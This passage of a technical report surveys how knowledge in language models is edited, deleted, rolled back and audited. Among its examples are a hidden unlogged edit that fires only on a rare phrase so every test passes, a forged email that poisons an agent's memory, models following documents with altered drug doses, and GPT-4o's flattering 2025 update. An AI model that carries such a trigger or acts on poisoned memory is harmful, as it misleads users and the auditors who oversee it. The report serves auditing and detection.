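Memory tables leave it to training to decide what goes into the tables and what goes into the rest of the network. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should control this themselves, with a method called gradient routing. The usual weight update acquires a mask:

w_i ← w_i − η · m_i(x) · ∂L/∂w_i

If the mask m_i(x) is 0, the training example x can't change weight i. A developer could, for instance, label all texts about biology and let them change only a reserved group of weights. Deleting that group after training should remove most of the model's knowledge of biology.

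Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories. They routed stories about forests to extra neurons, which they later deleted. The method also worked when they labelled only some of the forest stories. They attribute this to what they call absorption, in which the extra neurons, once they represent forests, also become active on unlabelled forest stories and so take up part of what the model learns from them.

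In late 2025, Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues published a refinement called selective gradient masking. Text on the reserved subject updates only the reserved weights. On text that is clearly about other things, the network runs with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. They trained a model this way on Wikipedia, then deleted the weights reserved for biology. When some labels were wrong, this gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than leaving texts labelled as biology out of training. Relearning biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

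The slow relearning suggests that little biology remained elsewhere in the network. The method is the best answer so far to the problem of second copies, because it controls where knowledge goes during training. But it assigns a place to a whole subject, so a developer could use it to delete biology but not to change one fact, such as the maximum dose of a drug. She also has to choose the subjects before training, when nobody knows which facts will need correcting.

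FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, assigns weights to sources of data instead of subjects. It is a mixture of experts, a network that contains several feed-forward networks (the experts) and a router that chooses among them for each token. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains an expert on their own documents, alongside a frozen copy of a public model. Because every expert is trained to work with the same public model, developers can combine the experts later without training them together. If a newspaper withdraws its data, developers can remove its expert. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its other abilities hardly changed.

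This design lets an auditor know which documents could have influenced each expert. But an expert has billions of weights, and facts are as entangled within it as in any other network. If a newspaper printed one wrong dose, no separate set of weights in its expert stores that dose. The same error may also have reached the public model or another owner's expert through a different document, and removing the newspaper's expert would leave those copies in place.

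### Local learning rules

Some advocates look for locality in how a network learns, rather than in its design. In ordinary training, the change to an early weight depends on errors at the output, which the algorithm passes back through the layers in between. Such distant information presumably doesn't reach a synapse in the brain, so a local learning rule uses only signals available at the connection itself, such as the activity of the two units it joins.

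As with synapses in the cortex, local signals don't guarantee localised changes. Even the toy unit from the beginning of this report followed a local rule, because it changed each weight by

learning rate × the unit's error × the weight's own input

This formula uses only local information, but correcting the answer for (1, 1) spoiled the answer for (1, 0). This happened because the two inputs shared a weight and the rule included no information about the older example.

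Predictive coding is the best-known local rule for networks with several layers. Each unit's error is the difference between its activity and a prediction computed from the layer before it. The activities first settle at values that minimise the total squared error. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other.

Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in 2024 that this order, in which activities change before weights, reduces interference. They give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing, but it can still smell the fish. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

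A network with three weights can represent this. The sight of the river, with value 1, activates a hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell. All three weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1. The new example has a sound of 0 and a smell of 1. In predictive coding, the hidden activity h settles where

(h − 1)² + (h − 0)² + (h − 1)²

is smallest, which is at h = 2/3. The weights then change according to the errors that remain. The table compares one step of this with one step of ordinary gradient descent, using learning rates (0.5 and 0.2) that reduce the expected sound by almost the same amount.

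| Method | Weights that change | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | – | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 2 of 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding | 3 of 3 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Predictive coding preserves the smell better, as Song and colleagues claim, but it changes more weights to do so, because it strengthens the connection to the smell to compensate for the weaker signal from the hidden unit. The local rule therefore improved behavioural locality here but worsened parameter locality, and an auditor who counted changed weights would prefer the method that did more damage. The smell has also fallen slightly, even though nothing about it was new.

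Sparse memory fine-tuning does the reverse, combining a non-local learning rule with a localised change. Its gradients travel back from the output through half of the network, but the change stays within the 500 slots that the developer selected. An update is confined by which weights an example may change and which inputs use those weights. A learning rule determines neither unless the network's activity is already sparse enough to keep different facts separate.

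## Can the knowledge that changes be kept outside the weights?

EngramEdit keeps its changes in a list beside the network's own tables. In other designs, developers freeze the trained network and keep all the knowledge that may need to change beside it, as text, as a list of stated beliefs, or as small sets of extra weights that switch on for certain questions. Text is the easiest to audit because anyone can read it. A list of beliefs is also readable, and it can come with rules for changing its entries. Extra weights are unreadable, but an editor can remove each set separately.

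### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in 2020, and many chatbots now use the method to answer questions about recent or private information. It has three steps:

1. A developer splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
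2. When a question arrives, the program converts it into a vector too and finds the passages whose vectors are most similar.
3. The program adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

To change Hale Textiles' address from Leeds to Oslo, an editor replaces the passage that gives it. She can undo the change by restoring the old passage, and a log can list the passages that the model received for each answer. The log can't show whether the model used those passages, and the model may instead answer from the many facts that ordinary training has already put into its weights.

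### Models that learn to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Researchers now call such systems limited-memory language models.

The main change is to the training text. GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark up about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each mark is a lookup with its result, so a sentence about the firm would become:

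Hale Textiles has its headquarters in [look up: Hale Textiles, headquarters → Leeds] Leeds.

The lookups also supply the database, which has 54.6 million entries. During training, the loss leaves out the values that the lookups return:

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every token xₜ that isn't part of a returned value

The model therefore learns to write the lookup and to continue the sentence using its result. Training never penalises it for failing to predict the first "Leeds", and it can predict the second by copying the first. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the database entry with the most similar wording and inserts its value into the text.

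The model, which has 382 million weights, scored 31.9% on a test of factual accuracy in biographies. An ordinary model of the same size scored 14.0%, and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights scored 34.0%. RAG on a similarly small model did slightly worse than lookups on biographies but much better at filling in missing facts, probably because whole articles cover more than individual entries.

To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They removed the database entries for 5% of the material and compared the result with a model that had never learned it. A statistical test found no significant difference, and the model's other abilities didn't suffer. The best method that deletes knowledge by further training caused some damage. They describe editing as equally simple, since it only requires changing an entry, but the evidence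 they emphasise is about deletion.

Some facts got into the weights anyway. With the database switched off, the model still completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with the database and 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of these completions may be good guesses, such as "actor" for somebody in the film industry, but probably not all of them are.

### What survives a deletion

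A deleted fact can survive in the weights or elsewhere in the database. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, distinguished these cases by asking the same 382-million-weight model each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups disabled.

With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher 38.5% reported by Zhao and colleagues, because the tests differ. In the audit, a disabled lookup returned "unknown", and the model may have accepted that result. The figure shows that the weights rarely override the database, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they contain almost no knowledge.

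With lookups enabled, more answers survived. Besides the original database, Raeesi and Roed built small ones designed to make deletion harder.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
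| Related facts with the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the worst case, accuracy after deletion was about two-fifths of its previous level. For instance, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model retrieved another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the country's government. With a database that contained the country's largest city, the model gave New York as the capital.

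Part of this comes from a setting in the search program, which returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the lookup. A stricter program would return nothing in those cases. That should prevent some of these answers, but the program might also miss correct entries that are worded differently.

Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator mostly determines how complete a deletion is. This helps an audit, because an administrator can search a database for other entries that lead to the same answer, which she can't do with weights.

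*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written lookup with a vector. When the model needs a fact, its hidden state serves as the query, and the program returns a short piece of text linked to a source document. On questions about obscure people and things, a model with 360 million weights scored 46.5%, compared with 26.6% for a version with written lookups.

The new design is harder to audit in some ways. An auditor can read the returned text and trace its source, but she can't read the query. The database also has a separate entry for every marked mention of a fact, about 240 million for Wikipedia alone. If thirty articles mention the firm's address, an editor has to find and change thirty entries. The database also uses hidden states as keys, and further training of the model may make these keys unreliable. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem.

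### Stores of explicit beliefs

A database of facts has no procedure for deciding whether to accept a new one. In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which recorded a language model's yes-or-no answers and checked them against rules such as "if X is a dog, X is an animal". When answers conflicted, a solver changed whichever set was cheapest to change:

cost = total confidence in the changed answers + total weight of the broken rules

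If a model was 90% confident that a poodle is a dog and 60% confident that it isn't an animal, the solver would change the second answer. The system then added relevant beliefs to later prompts, which made the model's new answers more consistent too. The researchers had to supply the rules, but their later system, REFLEX (2023), got them from the model itself and raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

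Both systems relied on the model's confidence, so they could make a set of beliefs consistent without making it true. *Truth for Believable AI* adds outside evidence. Its store records each belief with its source and a confidence level c, the lower of two estimates. When a user tries to correct a belief, the system accepts the correction if

c < 0.75, or a separate collection of documents supports the correction

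Applied to the firm, the rule gives these results.

| Stored belief | What the documents contain | User's correction to Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, confidence 0.9 | Nothing about Oslo | Refused |
| Leeds, confidence 0.9 | Oslo | Accepted |
| Leeds, confidence 0.6 | Leeds | Accepted |
| None | Anything | Accepted |

The third row is a weakness that the paper acknowledges. A user can overwrite any weakly held belief, even when the documents contradict the user.

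The rule for confidence makes this worse, because it can protect a false claim better than the true one it replaced. An accepted correction enters the store with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold. Suppose the firm is still in Leeds and a user falsely reports a move to Oslo. If the system accepts the report, it will refuse a later correction back to Leeds unless the documents support it. It will also keep Oslo if it merely retrieves a document naming Leeds, because retrieved text doesn't override strongly held beliefs.

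Every accepted or refused revision is logged, but a correction that matches the stored value doesn't count as a revision. The system may say it was wrong only if the log contains a matching accepted change. In the main test, all 42 changes it marked as acknowledged had such an entry. The program enforces this rule, so the result was certain in advance and only confirmed that the code worked.

The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of an admission. The system's standard phrase included "I said", followed by the old value, but in 10 of 31 admissions it hadn't stated that value earlier in the conversation. Not every change leads to an admission, either. Of the 197 changes the system accepted, 155 concerned facts it had no belief about, so it had nothing to retract. An auditor should read the log instead of relying on what the system admits to users.

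A change's presence in the log also doesn't mean it was correct. When users contradicted a stored belief, the system accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. When it had no stored belief, it accepted everything, including 62 falsehoods. These rates come from a model with half a billion weights and 60 facts about countries, and they depend on what the document collection contained. They are weak evidence of how a larger system would do, but the link between accepted changes and log entries would hold for any model.

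### Switching in extra weights

Another group of methods stores each edit in a separate component and uses it only for matching questions. SERAC (2022) keeps the edits as a list of text. A classifier decides whether a question falls within an edit's scope, and if so, a second, smaller model answers it. GRACE (2022) stores a key and a replacement vector for each edit. When a hidden state is close enough to a key, the layer outputs the replacement vector instead. WISE (2024) trains a copy of one layer's weights and routes each question to either the copy or the original.

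GRACE's narrow matching probably explains why, in the tests by Jung and colleagues, it preserved unrelated answers well but inserted hardly any new ones.

SoLA, from Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, gives each edit its own LoRA module. The key is the hidden state at the last token of the training question. For a new question with hidden state q, the system finds the nearest key k and applies this rule:

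- If the distance between q and k is less than 0.01, use the frozen network together with the module for k.
- Otherwise, use the frozen network alone.

Suppose "Where is Hale Textiles' headquarters?" is 0.004 from the Oslo key, and a question about the founder is 0.03 away. The headquarters question activates the module and gets the answer "Oslo", while the founder question gets the original network's answer. To undo the edit, an editor deletes the key. If no other key is within 0.01 of the headquarters question, the network then processes that question exactly as it did before the edit and gives the old answer.

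In SoLA, later edits don't change existing modules or keys, so an auditor's record of them stays accurate. However, a question that used to match an older key may match a new one instead. MELO, an earlier method, groups edits into clusters and moves the centres of the clusters as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that more of these movements led to more questions activating the wrong module.

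Luo and colleagues tested the methods on classifying court documents and answering ZsRE questions. They measured accuracy on the documents and word overlap with the correct answer on ZsRE, both scored out of 1.

| Method | Edited documents | Other documents | Edited questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| GRACE | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| MELO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
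| SoLA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

SoLA's lead over MELO is small. In a third test, on correcting false statements by GPT-2 XL, it was worse than MELO at preserving text that was already accurate. The models tested are also old and small by current standards. Luo and colleagues believe SoLA is the first editing method that can revoke individual edits in this controlled way, but someone can also delete an entry from SERAC's list. The stronger claim for SoLA is that nothing else in the system has to change when an edit is removed.

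RILKE changes the model's hidden states while the model processes a question, again leaving the original weights frozen. According to *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), RILKE can handle long, free-form passages as well as short facts. To save memory, it groups related pieces of knowledge and trains one adapter for each group.

*Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026), by RILKE's developers at NEC Labs America, reports that RILKE remained accurate over 1,000 edits, while most competing methods began to deteriorate after about ten. RILKE's shared adapters may be a disadvantage for an audit, because deleting an adapter to withdraw one fact would also remove the related facts stored in it. The developers leave the risks of malicious or biased edits to future work.

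### The old belief in the frozen network

In all these designs, as in EngramEdit, the frozen network still contains the old answer, which can reappear while the edit is active.

How often this happens depends on the question and on how the system presents the stored text. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six leading models documents with deliberately altered facts, including drug doses. The models replaced their own correct answers with the documents' wrong ones more than 60% of the time. They did this less often when they were confident or when the altered figure was far from the truth. The study was mainly a warning about bad documents, but a model trained before the firm moved may also reject a correct document about Oslo, because it contradicts what the model learned just as an altered one would.

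Conflicting documents make this harder. Jian Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that models readily accepted a single coherent passage that contradicted their memory, but tended to favour their memory when given passages supporting each side. An old article about Leeds could therefore do harm out of proportion to its share of the collection.

More recent results show how much a model's performance depends on the way it accesses stored knowledge. *Kintsugi* compares different ways of giving a language model the same knowledge base with its own system, in which an ordinary program executes the rules without a language model. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed.

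| Access to the knowledge base | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) | Crafting (TextCraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 21 | 53 |
| In the prompt | 50 | 47 | 55 |
| Through tools | 97.8 | 36 | 97 |
| Rules executed directly | 100 | 52 | 100 |

Putting the rules in the prompt barely helped with two of the three kinds of task, even though the rules were good enough for a simple program to complete every task. These tests concern instructions and don't measure conflicts with remembered facts, but they show that correct, readable knowledge in the prompt can have little effect on what a model does.

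Training a model to rely on lookups seems to help. Feldman and colleagues found that most of their model's errors about obscure subjects came from retrieving the wrong text, fewer from failing to look something up, and very few from misusing the right text. Forcing a lookup before each answer improved scores by up to 9.3 percentage points.

### Leeds and Oslo with an updated store

Suppose an ordinary model learned in training that Hale Textiles is in Leeds and keeps its accounts in pounds. An editor then adds one entry to the model's store that gives Oslo as the company's headquarters. The table shows what is likely to happen.

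| Request | Knowledge used | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the headquarters? | The new entry | Oslo |
| Which city is the firm run from? | The new entry, if the search finds it | Oslo or Leeds |
| Which currency does it use? | The frozen network | Pounds |
| Who founded it? | The frozen network | Ruth Hale |
| Draft an invoice to the firm | Possibly both | An Oslo address and an amount in pounds |

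For direct questions, two things have to go right. If r is the probability that the search finds the entry and f is the probability that the model then follows it, the share of correct answers is about

r × f

With r = 0.95 and f = 0.9, this is 0.855, so roughly one answer in seven may still be Leeds. A log of the retrieved text lets an auditor identify the cause. If the Oslo entry is missing from the log, the search failed. If the entry is there but the answer is still Leeds, the model didn't use it. Nobody can make this distinction when a weight edit fails on a reworded question.

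The currency question is harder, because the answer would be wrong even if both probabilities were 1. *Truth for Believable AI*, for example, uses a fixed order for finding answers, in which the program looks in the belief store, then asks the network, then searches the documents, and only then applies a rule to derive the answer. If the store had no entry for the currency, the program would get "pounds" from the network before it reached the rule that leads from Oslo to kroner.

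Putting the rule ahead of the network would solve this case. An editor could also store the new currency herself, or record which entries depend on the headquarters, as a truth maintenance system does. But someone has to write these rules or list these consequences, and a request to draft an invoice may depend on dozens of them without the user asking about any directly.

A limited-memory model reduces the conflict because less of the old knowledge is in its weights. It doesn't derive the consequences either. If the database contains a separate entry for the firm's currency, that entry stays at "pounds" until an editor changes it, but she can at least find the outdated belief there. So far, researchers have shown this only with models of up to about a billion weights.

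### Auditing what agents remember

AI agents that work over many sessions already keep much of their changing knowledge outside the weights, in notes, user profiles and task lists. In principle, this makes their updates easy to audit. But *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on such systems and related topics, and found that few dealt with auditing or undoing changes.

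| What the work covers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing new information | 200 |
| Auditing how information was used | 88 |
| Rolling back changes | 27 |

None of the works reported how well a system recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources that took. Ding and colleagues describe the counts as estimates, not a census. They searched especially hard for work on oversight and recovery, so the imbalance may be greater in the field as a whole.

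The main obstacle is missing information about where a memory came from. Ding and colleagues argue that, besides its content, each memory should include its sources, who authorised it, where the agent may use it, and which decisions relied on it, among other things. Most systems explicitly store only the content. Many also condense old memories into summaries to save space, and a summary may omit the sources of the memories it replaces.

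Suppose an agent reads an email announcing that Hale Textiles has moved to Oslo and saves a note. A week later it condenses its notes into a client profile, which describes a Norwegian firm that pays in kroner, and uses the profile to invoice the firm. The email then turns out to be a forgery. An auditor can find and delete the note about Oslo, but if the profile doesn't list its sources, she may not think to check it. The profile is plain text and she could correct it in seconds, but the agent will go on using it until somebody notices the error. She also can't tell which decisions relied on the forged email, so she doesn't know that the invoice needs correcting.

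## Can an outsider check an edit and undo it?

An auditor can read and correct an agent's notes, but not a matrix of weights. To check a weight edit, she has to start from the developer's log. That log may be wrong, because editors make mistakes, or incomplete, because someone who edits a model covertly won't record the edit. She therefore needs ways to compare the log with the model.

### Log, weights and behaviour

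An audit of an edit covers three things: the log of what people say they did, the weights they actually changed, and the behaviour that followed. Any of these can be correct while another is wrong. Suppose a supplier's log contains one entry, "Hale Textiles, headquarters: Leeds → Oslo".

| What happened | Log | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor made the logged change and no other, but the model still invoices the firm in pounds | In order | In order | Wrong |
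| The model answers correctly after the right change, but the entry cites a source that never reported the move | Wrong | In order | In order |
| A colleague added an unlogged change that takes effect only after a rare phrase, so every test passes | Incomplete | Wrong | In order as far as anyone has tested |

If the supplier hands over the weights from before and after the updates, the auditor can check whether the logged updates account for the whole difference. This check would expose the colleague's change, but not the pounds or the bad source. She is in a much weaker position if she has only the edited model, for instance after downloading it from a site where anyone can upload a modified copy.

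### Reading an edit from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tested how much someone in that weaker position could find out. Its tracing method, EditScope, trains an edited model to output the answer that the edit inserted.

1. The researchers make 600 practice edits, each inserting one known answer, and save the edited matrix each time.
2. They place one of these matrices in the model and give the model five invented tokens as input. The tokens are always the same and mean nothing.
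3. They train other weights in the model until it responds to each matrix with the answer that the edit inserted, such as "Oslo".
4. They insert a matrix with an unknown edit and read the model's response.

The method therefore uses the edited matrix in place of a question. The table gives the percentage of new answers that the method identified, first for kinds of fact that appeared in the practice edits and then for kinds that didn't.

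| Editing method | Model | Familiar kinds of fact | New kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The paper attributes the high scores to overfitting. ROME makes the new answer far more probable than necessary, so the answer stands out in the matrix. AlphaEdit constrains the update, which makes the new answer much less prominent. This is a problem for auditing, because edits designed to cause less disturbance are also harder for an outsider to detect.

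Even a successful trace recovers only the new answer. A separate classifier picked the right kind of fact, such as a headquarters or a birthplace, from 30 possibilities 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. The paper has no method for recovering the subject, so the auditor might learn that somebody had written "Oslo" into the model, but not that the edit concerned Hale Textiles.

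Besides the edited weights, the auditor also needs hundreds of practice edits, and she has to know or guess the editing method. In the experiments, the practice edits all started from the unedited model, which she supposedly doesn't have. If she does have it, she can find the update by subtraction, although EditScope might still help her interpret the numbers.

### Undoing an edit without the original weights

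The same paper also tried to reverse edits without the original weights. Its method uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length 1, and the terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. A ROME update is a single rank-one matrix, usually a large one, so most of it tends to be in the first few terms. The method drops the first k terms and keeps the rest.

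Suppose the original matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and an edit adds 9 to the top-left entry, giving [[10, 0], [0, 1]]. The edited matrix splits into two pieces, of sizes 10 and 1. Dropping the larger piece removes the edit, but it also removes the original 1, leaving 0 in the top-left entry. A real matrix has thousands of pieces, so dropping one removes a much smaller share of its content, but the result still only approximates the original matrix.

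The researchers tried to undo 310 ROME edits and checked whether the model's next token then matched the original model's. It did in up to 94.5% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. One edit had moved the headquarters of the Hellenic Army to Glasgow, and undoing it returned GPT-2 XL's answer to "Athens, Greece". Removing the new answer was easier than recovering the old one. Llama 3 still gave the new answer in about 6% of cases, and in roughly one in seven it gave neither the new answer nor the original.

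Other editing methods were harder to reverse. The best results for MEMIT were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. The best result for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 was 64%, which required dropping 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of them. The paper found no loss of general ability after reversal, but tested this only for ROME edits with 15 pieces dropped.

These figures are also the best results from trying many values of k. Finding the best k requires comparing the results with the original model's answers, so an auditor without the original model would have to guess k or reuse a value from practice edits.

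Dropping pieces of a matrix can help show whether somebody has edited it. The researchers dropped between 0 and 15 pieces from a matrix in GPT-J and let the model continue ordinary text each time. It produced 2.46 different continuations on average when the matrix had been edited and 1.37 when it hadn't. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 against 1.36.

### Removing one edit and keeping the rest

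Dropping the largest pieces removes every edit they contain, including the ones an auditor wants to keep. With a complete log, she can subtract just the bad update, provided the edits don't overlap. If they do, the order of the edits matters.

As in the earlier example, a unit has two weights, both 1, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. One edit makes the input (1, 0) give 2, and a later edit makes (1, 1) give 7. Each edit makes the smallest change to the weights that reaches its target, so the log contains the updates (1, 0) and (2, 2).

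| State | Weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| After the earlier edit | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| After both edits | (4, 3) | 4 | 7 |
| Earlier edit subtracted | (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| Both edits subtracted | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting only the earlier update gives the wrong output for both inputs. The output for (1, 0) doesn't return to 1, because the later edit affects it too. The output for (1, 1) is no longer 7, because the editor calculated the later update on top of the earlier one. Starting from the original weights, she would have needed an update of (2.5, 2.5) instead of (2, 2).

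To remove an early edit properly, an outsider has to undo the later edits, remove the bad one and then recalculate the later ones. The log must therefore record the order of the edits and everything needed to repeat them. After thousands of edits this could take a lot of work, and the recalculated edits need new tests.

When edits multiply the weights, as in the method by Xu and colleagues, the order matters even if the auditor wants to remove all of them. After two such edits the matrix is R₂R₁W. Undoing R₂ and then R₁ gives back W:

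R₁ᵀR₂ᵀR₂R₁W = W

Undoing R₁ before R₂ gives R₂ᵀR₁ᵀR₂R₁W, which usually isn't W. Systems that store each edit separately, such as SoLA, avoid these calculations.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to remove selected edits without the original weights or a log of the edits. Their method keeps the large pieces of the edited matrix but multiplies each entry of their vectors by a factor between 0 and 1. Training sets these factors so that, on the facts to be undone, the model answers as it would if all the large pieces were removed. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the end of the subject's name. The auditor needs the edited model and a list of the facts to undo, but doesn't need to know about the other edits.

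Researchers made 100 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 and then undid 50 of them together. The table shows how often the resulting model's next token matched the original model's on the undone facts and the edited model's on the other 50.

| Editing method | Undone facts, before reversal | Undone facts, after reversal | Other edits, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT | 21% | 59% | 55% |
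| AlphaEdit | 26% | 50% | 57% |

The results for ROME are promising, but with MEMIT and AlphaEdit an auditor would lose over two-fifths of the edits she wanted to keep. These two methods spread each edit over several layers, which probably makes it harder to isolate. For such edits, Jiang and colleagues start at the highest edited layer and work down, correcting each layer before they adjust the one below it.

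Undoing one edit at a time usually did less harm than undoing many together. With SimIE, a method for long sequences of edits, 93% of the other edits survived when one was undone, compared with 80% when 50 were undone together.

A simpler approach is to use AlphaEdit to write the old answers back. In these CounterFact tests on Llama 3, this recovered about as many old answers as the new method and preserved more of the other edits, including 91% of those made with ROME. But on ZsRE, the new method usually preserved more. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, it preserved 77% of the other edits, compared with 47% for writing the old answers back.

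### Exact rollback without a change in behaviour

An editor can avoid approximations by saving the state before each edit. Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, built this into small language models that answer questions about invented worlds of causes and effects. Besides its ordinary weights, each model has a typed mechanism library, a set of slots that Xun divides by type of evidence. A slot lists which things affect which, and whether each effect is positive or negative. An editor can add or remove a link, or flip a sign so that a cause lowers something it used to raise. The software saves the library, makes the change, and either keeps the change or restores the saved copy.

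On each of three separately trained models with about 125 million weights, Xun undid 250 single edits and carried out 1,000 reversals with edits stacked 20 deep. Every rollback restored the library bit for bit and left the rest of the network unchanged. Xun notes that the design guarantees complete rollback, because the saved copy includes everything an edit can alter. The tests therefore show that the software works, but not that neural networks are easy to restore. A saved copy also doesn't solve the problem of overlapping edits, since using it to undo the third edit discards every later one too.

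However, the edits had almost no effect on the models' answers. In one test, Xun flipped 150 signs in the library, and the numerical answers moved by no more than 0.0002. Xun therefore does not claim that the edits change the model's behaviour, and describes the library as an index that helps route information inside the network.

In this case, the log and the stored state are both correct, but the belief hasn't changed. By the measures for an edit, the library would get perfect scores for rollback and behavioural locality but fail on target success. A readable slot can therefore mislead an auditor. Xun designed the network so that it could use the library's contents to produce its answers, but during training it learned to produce them without relying on the signs and links. Xun speculates that this happened because discrete codes suit addressing better than calculation. The experiment covers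 only artificial worlds and very small models.

### Comparing a model before and after

An auditor can only ask about changes she thinks of. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard tests therefore miss unexpected differences between versions of a model. Model diffing compares two versions directly and tries to describe how they differ, without questions prepared in advance.

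*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this using the models' hidden states on text unrelated to the new training. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and looked at the first five tokens of each. For each position j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (hidden state after training − hidden state before)

in the middle layer. They interpreted δⱼ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name a related word, and they added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added the difference, it produced something like a cake recipe.

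The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained on. With the information from the hidden states, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

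The trace is often less precise than a log entry. For the cake model, the agent described technical cookery instruction and scored 3 out of 5. An auditor would know from this to ask about baking, but might still have to find out which claims were false.

Finding no trace is weak evidence that nothing changed. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to documents that all share a subject, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed them. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages to keep the inserted claims out of unrelated answers, but doing so probably also makes an update harder for an outsider to detect.

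Other methods need less access. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens on ordinary text, and lists the tokens whose scores change most often. It could also separate two subjects when a model had been fine-tuned on both, which would help an auditor who suspects a log is missing an entry. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model asked to describe the differences did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described them in more general terms.

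*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends diffing to models with different designs. It gives a hypothetical example in which diffing could have revealed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update before release.

All these methods look for differences on a broad sample of text, so they suit training that affects a model widely. A single edit with good behavioural locality should leave the model's behaviour unchanged on most of that text. An auditor who doesn't know that the edit is about Hale Textiles is unlikely to find that out from a random sample. She could compare the weights to see that something had changed, and use a log to work out which questions to ask.

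### Can a removed fact come back?

The reversal experiments also show that replacing a fact doesn't delete it. The models recovered their old answers without being given them again, so the information must have survived in the remaining weights.

Jiang and colleagues found another sign of this. They gave the edited Llama 3 the first token of the original model's answer and let it continue. After ROME edits, the model never produced that token on its own, but when it was given the token, 54% of the tokens that followed matched the original answer. Some of these matches probably come from ordinary grammar rather than the old fact, so the figure overstates how much of the fact survived.

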